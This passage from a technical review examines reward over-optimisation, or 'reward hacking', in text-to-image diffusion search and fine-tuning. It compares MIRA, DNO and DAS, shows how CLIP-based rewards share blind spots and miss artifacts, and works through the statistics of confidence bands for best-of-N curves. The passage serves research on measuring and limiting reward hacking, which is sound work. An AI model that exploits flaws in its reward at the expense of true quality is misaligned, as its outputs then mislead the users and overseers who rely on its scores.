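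MIRA also drifted less than DNO. On CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, its outputs were 0.063 from a reference set of 900 base-model images, compared with 0.281 for DNO. But a method that changes images little will also drift little, so a fairer test would stop DNO early, when its reward matched MIRA's. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs in this way. Runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty mainly changed how long they took to reach those rewards.

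In the human study, 100 anonymous volunteers compared images from MIRA and DNO in an online form. They saw the prompt and two images in random order and chose the one they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against beauty as they saw fit. A vote for both or neither counted as half. MIRA won 80.3% of the comparisons. In separate studies with newer models, it won 55.75% against DNO on SDXL and 63.35% against another noise optimiser, ReNO, on SDXL-Turbo.

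Zhai and colleagues limited the study to 50 images to save the volunteers' time. If people mostly agree about each pair, extra voters add little precision, and 50 pairs give a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points. With that error, the 80.3% is clearly above one half, but the 55.75% may not be. The percentages also depend on the baseline, since DNO's over-optimised images are easier to beat than those from best-of-N.

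When MIRA had the same amount of time as its competitor, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images in 53% of comparisons with best-of-50, 58% with Feynman–Kac steering, and only 38% with DAS, a particle method. MIRA did much better when the reward was brightness or darkness, winning 73% to 82% of comparisons with these methods. However, the instructions to GPT-4o favoured natural lighting and discouraged completely black or white images, which suits MIRA because it is designed to avoid such results.

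### Applying the reward gradually

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces DAS, which uses SMC to sample from the tilted distribution. MIRA compares an image with what one particular starting noise would have produced, but DAS can return a completely different image as long as the base model is reasonably likely to make it.

At each step, the particles aim for a distribution proportional to

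$$p_t(x_t)\,\exp\big(\lambda_t\,r(\hat x_0)/\beta\big),$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the denoised estimate and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image. Suppose the estimates for two particles differ in reward by 2, and β is 1. The better one is favoured by 1.2 to 1 when $\lambda_t$ is 0.1, and by 7.4 to 1 at the end. As Jain and colleagues note, this reduces the bias from poor estimates at high noise levels. DAS also uses the reward's gradient to nudge each particle towards higher rewards. The particle weights then correct for the nudge, as *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes.

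Kim, Kim and Park report rewards at least as high as those from fine-tuning, with images that stayed varied and scored well on other rewards. They treat low diversity as a sign of over-optimisation. Later papers report less favourable results for particle methods in general. *VASR* (2026) finds that existing particle methods lose diversity, and in the strong-tilt tests of *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), SMC could raise the reward only by reducing diversity.

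Even perfect sampling would keep any errors in the final reward, so DAS needs the same checks as any other search.

### Rewards with the same blind spots

Checking outputs with a second reward can reveal only the errors that the two rewards don't share. Suppose each reward equals true quality plus a shared error plus an error of its own, and all of these are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If a search raises the first reward by 3 points, then on average the second reward rises by 2 and true quality rises by 1. The difference between the two rewards reveals the first reward's own error, but the second reward still overstates the improvement by 1 point because of the shared error.

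Image rewards are often built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the Aesthetic Score uses its features, as Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Four of the five rewards in Ye and colleagues' cross-reward tests therefore depend on CLIP. Such a test can still be useful, since CLIPScore, which also comes from CLIP, showed that DNO's images matched their prompts poorly.

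Hong and colleagues tested whether rewards detect unrealistic artifacts, using 202 pairs of images in which only one image had them. Counting ties as half, eight existing rewards scored the clean image higher in only 39% to 68% of pairs. ImageReward did best at 68%, while HPS reached 53% and the Aesthetic Score 42%. Two rewards that check images against their prompts gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. Most of these rewards would therefore be poor at detecting artifacts introduced by a search.

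Combining rewards has the same limit. In the example with normal errors, choosing by the average of four rewards would improve quality 15% more than choosing by one, and averaging more rewards could raise that figure to at most 22%. Without the shared error, four rewards would improve quality 26% more than one.

Hong and colleagues found this pattern in training. Combining HPS with an object detector made the gains more balanced, but the artifacts remained. To address what these two rewards missed, they added a third from an image-language model prompted to detect artifacts. They found the prompt by automatic search using about 200 labelled images, and the resulting reward was higher for the clean image in 80% of the pairs. Adding this reward to the other two raised a realism score from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered an aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

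Averages can also hide conflicts between rewards, so *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many images improve on every reward at once. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on HPS alone, 88% of its images beat the original model's on HPS, but only 8% beat them on all four rewards. Weighted sums of the four rewards raised that share to about 13%, and the paper's own method, which sets a separate target for each prompt, raised it to 17%.

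Ba and colleagues measured how well each of four rewards predicted human preferences. Accuracy ranged from 60% for CLIP to 88% for HP. Ten annotators then compared the paper's method with others on 300 prompts. It won 80% of comparisons against a weighted sum of all four rewards, but only 61% against a model tuned on HP alone. This suggests that one good reward can be better than a mixture that includes weak ones.

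### Telling a peak from noise

A peak or plateau on a plot may be due to chance. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how much data it takes to tell. Its main example uses best-of-N on 100 exam questions, with every N from 1 to 64. Drawing 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve. But someone who picks the highest point after seeing the whole curve will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Choosing safely requires a confidence band that contains the true curve at all 64 points at once.

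Suppose the band should extend 3.1 percentage points (1/32) either side of the estimate and contain the true value 95% of the time. For a single N chosen in advance, the normal approximation requires about 980 trials, each on a randomly chosen question. Covering all 64 points on the curve at once takes about 2,900 trials, or 3,000 with Sarkar and Baichoo's exact version. Each trial uses 64 answers, so 3,000 trials use 192,000 answers, 30 times as many as drawing the curve does.

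Much of this effort goes into differences between questions. If a model always got half the questions right and the other half wrong, its result on a random question would be as uncertain as a coin flip, but one pass through the list would give its exact accuracy. In the stored data that Sarkar and Baichoo examined, such differences typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance at N = 64. Their paired audit covers every question once per round, groups the rounds in pairs, and estimates the remaining variance from disagreements between a question's two results. It also stops drawing long runs of answers once the largest values of N are settled. It needed 79,133 answers, which cost $1.91 instead of $4.61. With a band twice as wide, however, the simpler designs were cheaper.

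The audit needs fewer labels than answers, because an answer needs one only if it scores higher than all the answers before it. A run of 64 answers requires 4.7 labels on average, and the audit used 6,160. Keeping this number low matters when a person has to supply the labels.

Even this band can confirm only large differences. To establish a decline, the band at the larger N must lie entirely below the band at the smaller N, so the two estimates must differ by more than about 6 points. In the example, which used the model's own confidence as the reward, accuracy rose by 3.1 points, from 73.6% at N = 1 to 76.7% at N = 64, and a band this wide cannot be expected to confirm that rise. The audit did confirm that coverage, which reached 96.0%, was more than 12 points above the accuracy of best-of-64.

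Large declines seem to be rare at these values of N. Among 217 sets of stored answers and scores, no curve at N = 64 was more than 3.1 points below its best earlier value, and in the main group of 185, the median curve came within 3.1 points of its best by N = 10. A two-point dip in a plot based on a few thousand answers is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation. A user can choose the smallest N whose lower limit is within an acceptable distance of the band's highest upper limit, instead of looking for the exact peak. If the band contains the true curve, this choice loses no more accuracy than that distance.

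These figures apply only to the 100 questions on the list. To extend the result to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin that depends on the number of questions. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 20 points for 100 questions and 3.1 points for about 4,000.

Answering a narrower question takes less data. Suppose a user decides in advance to compare N = 16 with N = 256 on the same problems, and expects exactly one of the two settings to give a correct answer on 20% of them. Just over 600 labelled problems would be enough to detect a five-point fall in accuracy four times out of five.
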